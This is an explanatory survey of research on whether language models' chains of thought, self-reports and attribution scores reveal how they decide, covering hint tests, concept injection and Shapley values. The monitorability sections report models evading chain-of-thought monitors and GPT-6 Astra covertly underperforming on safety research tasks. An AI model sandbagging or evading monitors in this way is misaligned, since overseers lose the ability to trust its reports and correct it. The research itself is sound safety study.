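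Suppose a model tends to answer "yes". Asked whether the Rhine is longer than the Elbe, it writes that the Rhine is 1,230 kilometres long and the Elbe 1,094, and answers yes. Asked whether the Elbe is longer than the Rhine, it writes that the Elbe is 1,250 kilometres long, and again answers yes. Neither reply looks suspicious by itself. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures of language models are hard or impossible to detect without comparing responses to related inputs. In a hint test, the answer should stay the same with or without the hint, while in a paired-question test like this one, the two answers should be opposite.

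A single contradiction proves little, since a model guessing at random gives the same answer to both questions half the time. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore sampled each question repeatedly and checked whether the model consistently favored one answer. They found consistent contradictions in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

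The 0.04% from the paired-question test is not directly comparable to the 25% from the hint test, and it doesn't show that Claude's reasoning is nearly always faithful. The hint test counts only cases where an outside influence has already changed the answer. The paired-question test counts all pairs, including the many where the model has learned the facts, and it can detect only influences that push both answers the same way.

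### Whether an omission makes the steps idle

In the hint tests, the written reasoning may affect the answer even when it doesn't mention the hint. Suppose a hint favours option C, and the model writes four steps that lead to C without mentioning the hint. The hint may have led straight to the answer, in which case the steps had no effect. Or it may have influenced which steps the model wrote, and those steps may then have led to C. The invented length for the Elbe could work in the same way, if the lean towards "yes" produced the false figure and that figure produced the answer.

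Researchers can distinguish these cases by combining the tests. They can delete the hint and keep the four steps. If the model still answers C, but doesn't when both are removed, the steps are enough to carry the hint's influence. Researchers can also keep the hint and prevent the model from writing steps. If it still answers C, it didn't need the steps. Both results can hold for the same answer, which then has two sufficient causes.

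According to Exame, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found in work published in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint passed other measures of faithfulness. The 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore measures how often the model disclosed the hint. In the other 75% of cases, its account left out something that made a difference, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the rest was true.

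The omission is serious for some purposes but not for others. An applicant rejected because of a stray remark in a reference letter would want to know about the remark, even if the model also reasoned about the applicant's qualifications. A mathematician checking a proof, however, can ignore the hint and examine the steps.

The reasoning can also mislead its reader. The UK AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra check records from a security simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. Exame reports that the checking model missed 19% of the violations when it had only the actions, and 51% when it also had the full chain of thought. OpenAI didn't publish the number of records or an explanation for the difference. The two models come from the same family and may miss the same things, so another checker might have done better. In other tests, presented at the machine learning conference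 ICML, reading the chain of thought revealed problems that the actions alone did not.

### Tasks that need the reasoning

The hints in these experiments were easy to use. A model that reads "the answer is C" can write "C" without any working, so it doesn't need to mention the hint. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that this limits what the results show. They distinguish reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that computes it, and expect the most harmful behaviour to need the second kind because such behaviour takes many steps. When they repeated earlier experiments with tasks too hard to do without written steps, the models wrote out the relevant reasoning. For instance, if the hint gives the answer only as the result of a long calculation, the model will probably write out the calculation.

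Monitorability is how well someone who reads a model's reasoning can tell what the model is doing. A chain of thought can be useful for this even if it omits a good deal. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* said that monitoring the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could evade such monitoring in adversarial tests, mostly when researchers instructed it to. OpenAI suggests in the card that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

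Whether a model needs to write out its reasoning depends on the model as well as the task. A stronger model may do a calculation in a single pass that a weaker one has to write out. The argument from necessity therefore covers fewer tasks as models improve, and nobody can tell which ones from the task alone. To find out, researchers have to stop the model from writing its reasoning and see whether it can still do the task.

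### Doing more without writing it down

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) examined how well models perform without a chain of thought and how well they can control its contents when asked. They reported in November that the ability to reason without written steps rose with improvements in pretraining and with some changes to network architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the written reasoning. They conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers build more intelligent systems.

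The measure of pretraining used here is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the logarithm of perplexity for several models, measured on the company's own code. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major mathematical results in 2026. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the last of these models. A model that predicts better has in effect learned to do more computation before each token, and some of that computation can replace steps that an earlier model had to write out.

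*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), a post by the LessWrong user draganover, collects further evidence that perplexity correlates strongly with how well models perform without written reasoning. Developers usually change several things between models, so a correlation across models can't show that better prediction alone is responsible for the better performance.

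Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem without writing anything may still write an accurate account when it does reason in text. The evidence on control is also mixed. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the study's tests, the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitoring. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) treats the link between control and monitorability as an open question and cites findings that models control their reasoning much less well than their final answers.

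Readers can now infer less from what a chain of thought leaves out. When a model needs written steps for a task, a chain of thought with no sign of some consideration is fair evidence that the consideration played little part. The evidence is much weaker when the model can do the same work without writing out the steps. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026) quotes a passage reporting that, in most of the sessions where staff first noticed this, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform. That doesn't settle whether there was such a decision.

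Developers can influence how informative the reasoning is. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers sometimes makes reasoning easier to monitor, depending heavily on the training data. It also found that better performance didn't imply more transparent reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that scoring the reasoning itself during training may make it a less faithful guide to how the model decides.

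*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. This training improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and it helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models without that problem. But a monitor can often predict an answer from reasoning that doesn't name the answer's causes. For example, if a model always argues for the hinted option and never mentions the hint, anyone could predict its answer from its reasoning.

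Written reasoning also costs money. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a larger one with a short chain. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power, which matters to a company that handles millions of requests. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits for perplexity and other measures, and stay within them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

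## Whether a model can report its own internal states

When a model works something out without writing it down, the intermediate results are still in its activations. Researchers have asked whether a model can report what its activations contain, which they call introspection, after the human ability to know one's own thoughts. A correct report alone doesn't show introspection, because the model may have guessed, repeated something it learned in training, or worked out the answer from text that anyone could read.

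### Public evidence about private states

Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, proposed a "lightweight" definition under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. In their example, a model writes a short sentence about elephants and then judges whether its sampling temperature is high or low. A high temperature makes text more erratic, so the setting can affect the judgment through the sentence.

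*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, then shows them the thermometer when they wake up and asks whether they have a fever. Their answer may be accurate, and their temperature did cause it, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, meaning that the system must get information about its own states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because someone with the weights and enough computing power can measure almost anything inside a network.

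They then repeated the temperature test with four GPT and Gemini models, asking for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one, or just a sentence, at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. Other models shown the same prompts and sentences judged the temperature as accurately as the model that had written them, and neither did better than chance.

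Temperature is especially hard for a model to report, though, because it is applied outside the network, and the model's only evidence of it is the tokens already sampled. A model that fails this test might still be able to report something its own layers computed.

Other experiments test whether a model can report its own activations. In one design, researchers sort sentences into two groups by a pattern in a model's activations, show the model some of the labeled sentences, and ask it to label new ones. A model could succeed by sensing its activations or by using only the content of the sentences. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested the second possibility in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by training simple classifiers on the vectors for the input tokens, before any layer had processed them. These classifiers did as well as the models or better.

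The sentences in that experiment described actions such as telling a crying baby "I hated her", and some of the labels depended on whether the action was wrong. A model could predict those labels by learning to recognize wrongdoing from the examples, without using its activations. When Singh and colleagues used labels based on an arbitrary pattern unrelated to wrongdoing, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level they would have reached by always choosing the more common label.

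The same researchers re-examined a test of whether models can report how strongly they hold a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt contradicts it. A classifier given only two words, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted the correct strength category for Llama 3 70B in 50% of cases, while the model itself was correct in 46%.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) applied the same standard to claims that models can control their activations. Four models repeated a fixed sentence for 50 turns and received a score each time, based on a pattern in their activations that they weren't told about. Since the text never changed, a model could raise its score only by changing its internal state. The effects were small and inconsistent.

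### Lindsey's criteria

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets out four criteria for a report that demonstrates introspection, including accuracy and grounding. A report is accurate if it is true, and grounded if it depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. If a model says it is a transformer because it was trained to say so, its report is accurate but not grounded.

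Internality means that the state's influence on the report doesn't pass through the model's earlier output. If a model generates several sentences about bread and then a remark that it seems fixated on bread, the remark could be based on those sentences alone. The temperature reports also fail this criterion.

The last criterion, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to test. The model must register that it is in a certain state, not just express that state. Suppose researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It may write "I am thinking about" because that is a natural way to begin, and then "love" because of the push. The sentence is true, but the model did not register anything about itself before the last word. Lindsey says the experiments offer only indirect evidence on this criterion.

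### Injecting a concept

Lindsey puts a known state into the network to establish what a correct report would be. The procedure, called concept injection, starts with a vector for a concept such as bread. To get this vector, Lindsey records the activation at one layer just before the model answers "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average activation for the same request about other words. If activations had only three numbers, and the bread prompt gave (2, 5, 1) and the average was (2, 1, 1), the vector for bread would be (0, 4, 0).

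In the prompt, researchers tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials. They then ask whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. On injection trials, software multiplies the vector by a chosen strength and adds the result to the activations while the model reads the question and answers it. With a strength of 2, the vector (0, 4, 0) becomes (0, 8, 0) before the software adds it. This is called steering. The prompt is the same on every trial, so the model can't use it to work out whether an injection has taken place.

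Lindsey counted a reply as a success if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. The production models never falsely claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

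Suppose a model performs at this level in 200 trials, half of them with an injection, and says "no" whenever it fails to detect one. All 20 of its "yes" answers are right, but 80 of its 180 "no" answers (44%) are wrong. A report of an injected thought would therefore be good evidence that there was one, but a denial would be very weak evidence that there wasn't.

The model often failed to notice weak injections, and strong ones produced garbled text or replies dominated by the concept. In one trial with "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

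To check whether an injection simply makes "yes" more likely, Lindsey injected the same vectors during unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the models didn't say yes more often. Post-training seems to matter, since models that had only been through pretraining did no better on injection trials than their false alarms would predict. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which light fine-tuning raised detection to as much as 95.5%, without false alarms, on concepts that weren't in the training set.

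### Noticing that something is unusual

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of coherent replies and Llama in 32%, with no false alarms in a few dozen control trials. Neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple".

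If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have resembled it, but they didn't. Even a correct guess is weak evidence of detection, because steering a model towards bread makes it more likely to write about bread even if it hasn't detected the injection. Lederman and Mahowald also mentioned the concept's name earlier in the conversation. This helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection, which suggests that the two abilities rely on different processes.

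Lederman and Mahowald found that the results depended heavily on the wording of the question. At one setting, after an injection, Qwen said in 29% of coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen said yes to the real question more often than to these at the same setting, so they conclude that it does detect something unusual.

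Singh and colleagues asked whether the models detect only that something is unusual. In Lindsey's design, a "yes" could mean that the model detected an injection or just that it detected something unusual, and both are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept.

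| Trial | Have the activations been altered directly? | Is something unusual? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | No | No |
| Injected concept | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt that pushes a concept | No | Yes |

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the first two kinds of trial, but they often reported an injection when only the prompt had pushed the concept. Singh and colleagues then offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Claude might do better, but researchers outside Anthropic can't test this because they can't alter its activations.

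A system can detect an anomaly without representing its own state. Suppose a program measures the overall size of an activation, normally about 10, and prints "my activations were altered" whenever it exceeds 12. If injections raise it to 14, the program's reports are always correct, and they are also grounded and internal. But nothing in the program represents the fact that it has a thought about bread, or any thought at all. Singh and colleagues compare this to sentiment analysis, where a model uses its activations to label a film review as negative. The label depends on the activations, but nobody takes it as a report about them. They add that even a model that could tell injections from prompts might have learned to recognise the signature of each, so evidence about its internal organisation is also needed.

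*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) provides some evidence of this kind. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens, or at none of them, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't draw on anything it had already written. Three models with 4 to 12 billion weights named the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. A general bias towards "yes" couldn't produce this result, and the concept's meaning alone couldn't either, since accuracy was low when the researchers put the concept's name in the text without injecting anything.

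The researchers traced the answers to two small groups of attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. The "gate" heads affected whether the model reported a position, and the "router" heads affected which position it named. When the researchers copied gate signals from an injection at one position and router signals from an injection at another, the models named the position the router signals came from in about 38% to 40% of trials and the position the gate signals came from in 3% to 5%.

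Zou and colleagues reject anomaly detection as a rival explanation. They argue that detecting an internal change counts as introspection under Lindsey's criteria if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into words. The disagreement is partly about how strictly to define "introspection". On either view, the experiment shows that these models can locate a disturbance. However, it used the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, and the models still reported an injection in 11% to 37% of the trials without one.

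### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for privileged access without using the models' activations. They asked models to predict properties of their own answers, such as the second character of their reply to "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would continue with "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The models were poor at this at first, so the researchers trained each one to predict its own behaviour. They also trained other models to predict that same behaviour, using the same number of examples.

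On new kinds of question, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was correct about itself 49.4% of the time, and Llama was correct about GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. More training examples didn't close the gap. When Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour through further training, its predictions matched the new behaviour more often than the old, although they hadn't trained it to predict the new behaviour.

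The comparison controls for what an outsider could learn from examples, but GPT-4o and Llama are very different systems. A model resembles itself more than any other model, and a close relative of Llama might predict it nearly as well as Llama predicts itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. It compared how well a model's answers about sentences matched its own probabilities and those of a nearly identical model, and found no advantage for its own beyond what similarity would explain.

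Binder and colleagues suggest that their models internally simulate the start of the reply and then read off the property. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story. It would also make the ability less useful, because anyone who wants to know what a model will say can run it. It would be more valuable for a model to know whether it will abandon its answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" Llama correctly predicted this about itself in 74.5% of cases, while GPT-4o correctly predicted it about Llama in 76.5%.

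*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models predict their own behavior better than other models do, without special training. In the four tasks of Introspect-Bench, a model predicts a particular word in its reply, predicts its choice in an ethical dilemma, identifies which of several similar questions led to a given reply, or guesses a secret word from clues that a fresh copy of itself wrote. The models had to answer without written reasoning, so they couldn't draft the reply first. On average they predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, by a margin that chance would produce about 2% of the time. As in Binder's experiment, similarity could account for some of this.

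In the dilemma task, GPT-5.2's quick predictions were closer to the choices it made after reasoning than its ordinary quick answers were. In a different model, Qwen3-32B, the researchers found that asking for a prediction spread the network's attention over more of the text, and they suggest that this leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, asking for a prediction may have helped GPT-5.2 think about the dilemma, and it could have arrived at the same choice without using any information about itself.

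### Reporting preferences learned in training

The experiments closest to asking a model for its reasons use preferences that researchers trained into it. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character had random weights on five attributes, so Macbeth might strongly prefer low ceilings and care little about floor space. The training data included the choices but not the weights. The researchers then estimated the weights behind the models' new choices and, in separate sessions, asked the models to state them.

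The correlation between stated and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models scored 0.10 and −0.01 on the same questions, so common sense about flats wasn't enough to produce accurate reports. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their own choices, because the two never appeared together. Training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to about 0.75 for characters whose weights weren't in those examples. It also raised the correlation for preferences the models already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. The modest correlations before this training are consistent with the partial match that Freedman and Toni found between stated and inferred reasons.

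Plunkett and colleagues say they didn't test for introspection. Training on the choices may have taught the models how to choose and, separately, what to say about it, in which case their reports would be accurate without depending on whatever drives the choices. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on self-reports can produce such reports, in a task where the researchers could check the causal path. Intervening on the internal state during training fixed the problem.

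In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked inside the network for a shared cause. They repeated the preference training on Qwen3-32B and tested the model during training. After 1,000 steps, the model's choices correlated with the target weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. For a long stretch of training, the model acted on preferences that it couldn't report accurately.

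The researchers then built 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter in each pair. They estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to the choices and to the reports, and compared the two patterns. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. This suggests that accurate reports tend to use the same parts of the network as the choices. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so a score can't establish whether a particular model reports accurately. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but produced by a process unconnected to the real cause of its choices.

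### From a detected concept to a reason

None of the injection experiments involved asking a model why it gave an answer. To detect an injected concept, a model only has to notice that something is out of place. A model that did this every time might still be unable to explain an ordinary answer, because the causes of an ordinary answer are not out of place. For example, if a model rejects a job applicant because of a short work history, the activations for that history are a normal result of reading the application, so an anomaly detector would not flag them. To explain the decision, the model would have to identify the work history, among everything else it had processed, as the reason for the rejection.

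Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests that a model can draw on its earlier internal states and still explain its output wrongly. Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 for the word that came to mind on reading a sentence, replaced its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey had injected the vector for "bread" before the replaced answer, Claude more often accepted the word as intended. Injecting it afterwards didn't have this effect, so Claude seems to have drawn on its earlier activations, as introspection would require. But it made up a reason why bread had come to mind, when the real cause was the injection.

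People can also give false reasons for their own choices. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a paper about systems trained to put activations into words, describes experiments in which participants chose between faces and then had to explain their choice. Many didn't notice that the experimenters had switched the faces, and gave reasons for choosing one they had rejected. The experimenters knew these reasons were wrong only because they had a separate record of the choice.

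## Tracing an output to the prompt and the training data

A researcher can investigate an output without asking the model about it. Changing the prompt and running the model again shows which parts of the prompt affected the output. Comparing the output with the training data can suggest which texts led the model to produce it. Both approaches score each word or document, and the meaning of the score depends on how the researcher calculated it.

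### Two scores for the same word

In occlusion, a researcher removes one part of the prompt, runs the model again and records the change. If f is the quantity of interest, such as the probability of an answer, the score for part i is:

Occlusion(i) = f(whole prompt) − f(prompt without i)

Suppose a model rates the sentiment of short reviews from −1 to +1 and gives these ratings:

| Text | Rating |
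|---|---|
| Neither word | 0 |
| "not" | −0.2 |
| "bad" | −0.6 |
| "not bad" | +0.4 |

Removing "not" lowers the rating from 0.4 to −0.6, so its occlusion score is 1.0. Removing "bad" lowers it from 0.4 to −0.2, so its score is 0.6. The scores add up to 1.6, four times the rating they are meant to explain, because each includes the effect of combining the two words.

Shapley values avoid this double counting. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The researcher starts with an empty text, adds the parts one at a time, notes how much each part changes the rating when it arrives, and averages over all possible orders. If "not" arrives first, it changes the rating by −0.2, and "bad" then adds 0.6. If "bad" arrives first, it changes the rating by −0.6, and "not" then adds 1.0. The Shapley value of "not" is therefore (−0.2 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.4, and that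 of "bad" is (0.6 − 0.6) / 2 = 0. For n parts, the formula is:

Shapley(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other parts, |S| is the number of parts in S, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly those parts come before i. The values always add up to the difference between the whole prompt and the empty one, which is 0.4 here.

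If the reviewer had left out "bad", the rating would have been negative, and the occlusion score reflects this. The Shapley value is zero because "bad" raises the rating when "not" is present and lowers it by the same amount when "not" is absent. Both scores are valid measures of different things, but neither shows that "not" reverses the meaning of "bad". The words' separate effects add up to −0.8, and the phrase scores 1.2 more than that. A list with one number per word can't represent this interaction.

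Occlusion can also miss a cause completely. Suppose a prompt contains two notices that a shop closes at six, and either is enough for the model to give the right closing time. Removing just one doesn't change the answer, so both get a score of zero. Shapley values would give each notice half the credit.

### What takes the word's place

Shapley values depend on the baseline, which is the input treated as having none of the parts. It might be an empty text, a row of blank tokens or an average over many other inputs. If the model above rated the empty text at 0.3 instead of 0, the Shapley value of "not" would fall to 0.25 and that of "bad" to −0.15. The word "bad" would then appear to lower the review's rating, even though the model would rate the phrase the same as before.

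Deletion also produces odd text. Removing "bad" from "The film was not bad" leaves "The film was not", which few reviewers would write. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, warn that a model's response to text unlike its training data may reveal little about how it processed the original. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as valid only if the model's training included the kind of altered input that defines the attribution. A researcher can avoid the problem by replacing "bad" with another word, such as "good", but the result then shows only the effect of using "bad" instead of "good".

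Tests of the scores have similar problems. In one kind of test, software keeps each word with a probability equal to its score and checks how much of the original output remains. Huang and Chan noticed that a method whose scores average 0.6 keeps about 60 words in 100, while one whose scores average 0.3 keeps about 30, so the first can do better simply because it keeps more of the text. When they made every method keep the same expected number of words, no method was consistently best at finding words sufficient to preserve the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that aren't equivalent. One measure checks whether the scores add up to the total change, which Shapley values do by definition.

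Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, had four Llama and Mistral chatbots classify film reviews and news articles about forced labour. Attribution methods typically gave the highest scores to tokens in the task instructions, such as the question itself. This is accurate but not much use to someone who wants to know what in the article led to the answer. Masking the words selected by attribution scores, by the models' self-explanations or by people lowered the models' confidence by about the same amount.

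### Long prompts

Occlusion needs one run of the model for each part it removes, so scoring every token in a 100,000-token prompt takes 100,000 runs. Exact Shapley values need a run for every combination of parts, which means 1,024 runs for 10 parts and over a million for 20. *Shapley in Context* (2026) suggests grouping words into larger units. This makes the calculation feasible, but a score for a whole paragraph doesn't show which sentence mattered.

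*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate every token's occlusion score. The number of runs it needs depends only on the accuracy required, not on the length of the prompt, and halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles that number. The proof assumes that interactions among tokens quickly become less important as the groups get larger. Experiments with Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, were consistent with this. The method needs access to the calculations inside the network, so ordinary users of a commercial chatbot couldn't apply it.

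The guarantees behind Shapley values also depend on the same input always giving the same output. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that random sampling usually breaks this assumption in language models. Researchers can largely avoid this problem by measuring the probability of one fixed answer, as Liaw and colleagues do, instead of comparing sampled answers.

### What the scores cannot show

A second sentiment model could rate "not" at 0.4, "bad" at 0 and "not bad" at 0.4. Its Shapley values would be the same as the first model's, 0.4 for "not" and 0 for "bad". But removing "bad" from the phrase wouldn't change this model's rating, whereas removing it turned the first model's rating negative. Someone who sees only the Shapley values can't tell which model produced them.

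*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a general result of this kind. It covers SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to a feature along a path from the baseline to the actual input. If a type of model is flexible enough, as neural networks normally are, any score for a feature is compatible with any behaviour of the model near the input. Someone who has only the scores is therefore not guaranteed to do better than guessing whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether changing it would have any effect.

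SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both questions even outside this worst case, in experiments with real networks trained on tables and images. The experiments didn't include language models, and the proof is for inputs that vary continuously, although Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to inputs with more than a few distinct values.

Scores near zero are especially easy to misread. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from such scores that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on its measure of patient survival. That conclusion doesn't follow, as the word "bad" in the first model shows. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running repeated counterfactual tests on the model itself.

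*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit, which applies to features that tend to vary together. Suppose two equally accurate models assess loan applicants, and applicants with higher salaries nearly always pay more tax. One model may rely mostly on salary and the other mostly on tax. A single ranking of features by importance must then be wrong about one of the models, unless it leaves salary and tax unranked. Researchers can still rank the features for one model, but the order may reverse when the developer retrains it.

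### Whether the scores help prediction

Attribution could still be useful if it improved simulatability, as recent models' self-explanations do. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) tested this with yes-or-no questions on 12 topics, including moral dilemmas, hiring and flattery. GPT-4 saw ten questions with a model's probability of answering yes to each, then predicted that probability for a new question. In some runs, the ten examples came with explanations, which were either lists of the 25 words scored highest by Integrated Gradients or by the network's attention, similar questions that the model had answered differently, or the model's own reasons.

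Averaged over the topics, no type of explanation reliably improved predictions. For one model, the prediction error was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 or 0.10 with them, on a scale where 0 is perfect. GPT-4 could use a good explanation, since its error fell from 0.54 to 0.16 when it was given the weights of a simple artificial model. Ten human predictors didn't clearly benefit from the explanations overall either. But the two models tested had only 3 billion and 7 billion weights, and both are now long out of date.

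A test from June 2026 had a better result, though the open models it used were also small. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. Giving it the highest-scoring sentence for the first answer raised the share of exact predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, but giving it only the highest-scoring word made almost no difference.

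For Llama, the highest-scoring sentence added 16.9 points and a randomly chosen one added 4.5, so the attribution picked out something useful. But GPT-5-mini's instructions didn't include the passage, so a sentence from it provided information about the subject as well as about the model, and a well-chosen sentence may have helped simply because it contained more relevant facts. When Hong and Roth used DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor, the gain from Llama's highest-scoring sentence was only 3.9 points.

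### When the model already knew the answer

Many chatbots search for documents and add them to the prompt before answering. One way to score a document's influence is to remove it and measure how much the answer changes. Suppose a document correctly states that a command works in an older version of a piece of software. If the model learned this in training, it gives the same answer without the document, so the document gets a low score, just as an irrelevant one would.

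Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested whether four attribution methods can tell these cases apart. They trained Llama 3 8B and two Qwen3 models, the larger with 32 billion weights, on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They then asked questions accompanied by six passages, three from that collection and three that the models hadn't been trained on. The researchers used each method's scores to guess which passages were from the collection. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% by chance. The methods also ranked the same passages differently before and after the training.

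The low score for the software document is correct by the definition of occlusion, since the answer doesn't depend on that document. The score misleads only people who take it to mean that the document doesn't support the answer. Trinh and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which identifies what affected an output, from corroborative attribution, which identifies what supports it. Someone who clicks on a citation to check a claim needs corroborative attribution, and a good citation may be to a document that had no effect on the answer.

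### Giving a training example more weight

The most direct way to find out what a model learned from a document would be to retrain it without that document. Doing this for every document would take one training run per document. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model by calculating how the weights would shift if one example counted slightly more in training, and how that shift would affect the output.

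Training reduces the loss, a number that is lower when the model gives the right text a higher probability. If a training example z gets a small extra weight ε, the loss on an output y changes by approximately:

Change in loss on y ≈ −ε × g(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) is the gradient for the example, a list of how the loss on z responds to each of the model's weights, and g(y) is the same list for the output. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction, and so how much that loss would rise if the weights shifted that way. Without H, the formula would multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results. The sum is large when the same changes to the weights would make both texts more probable.

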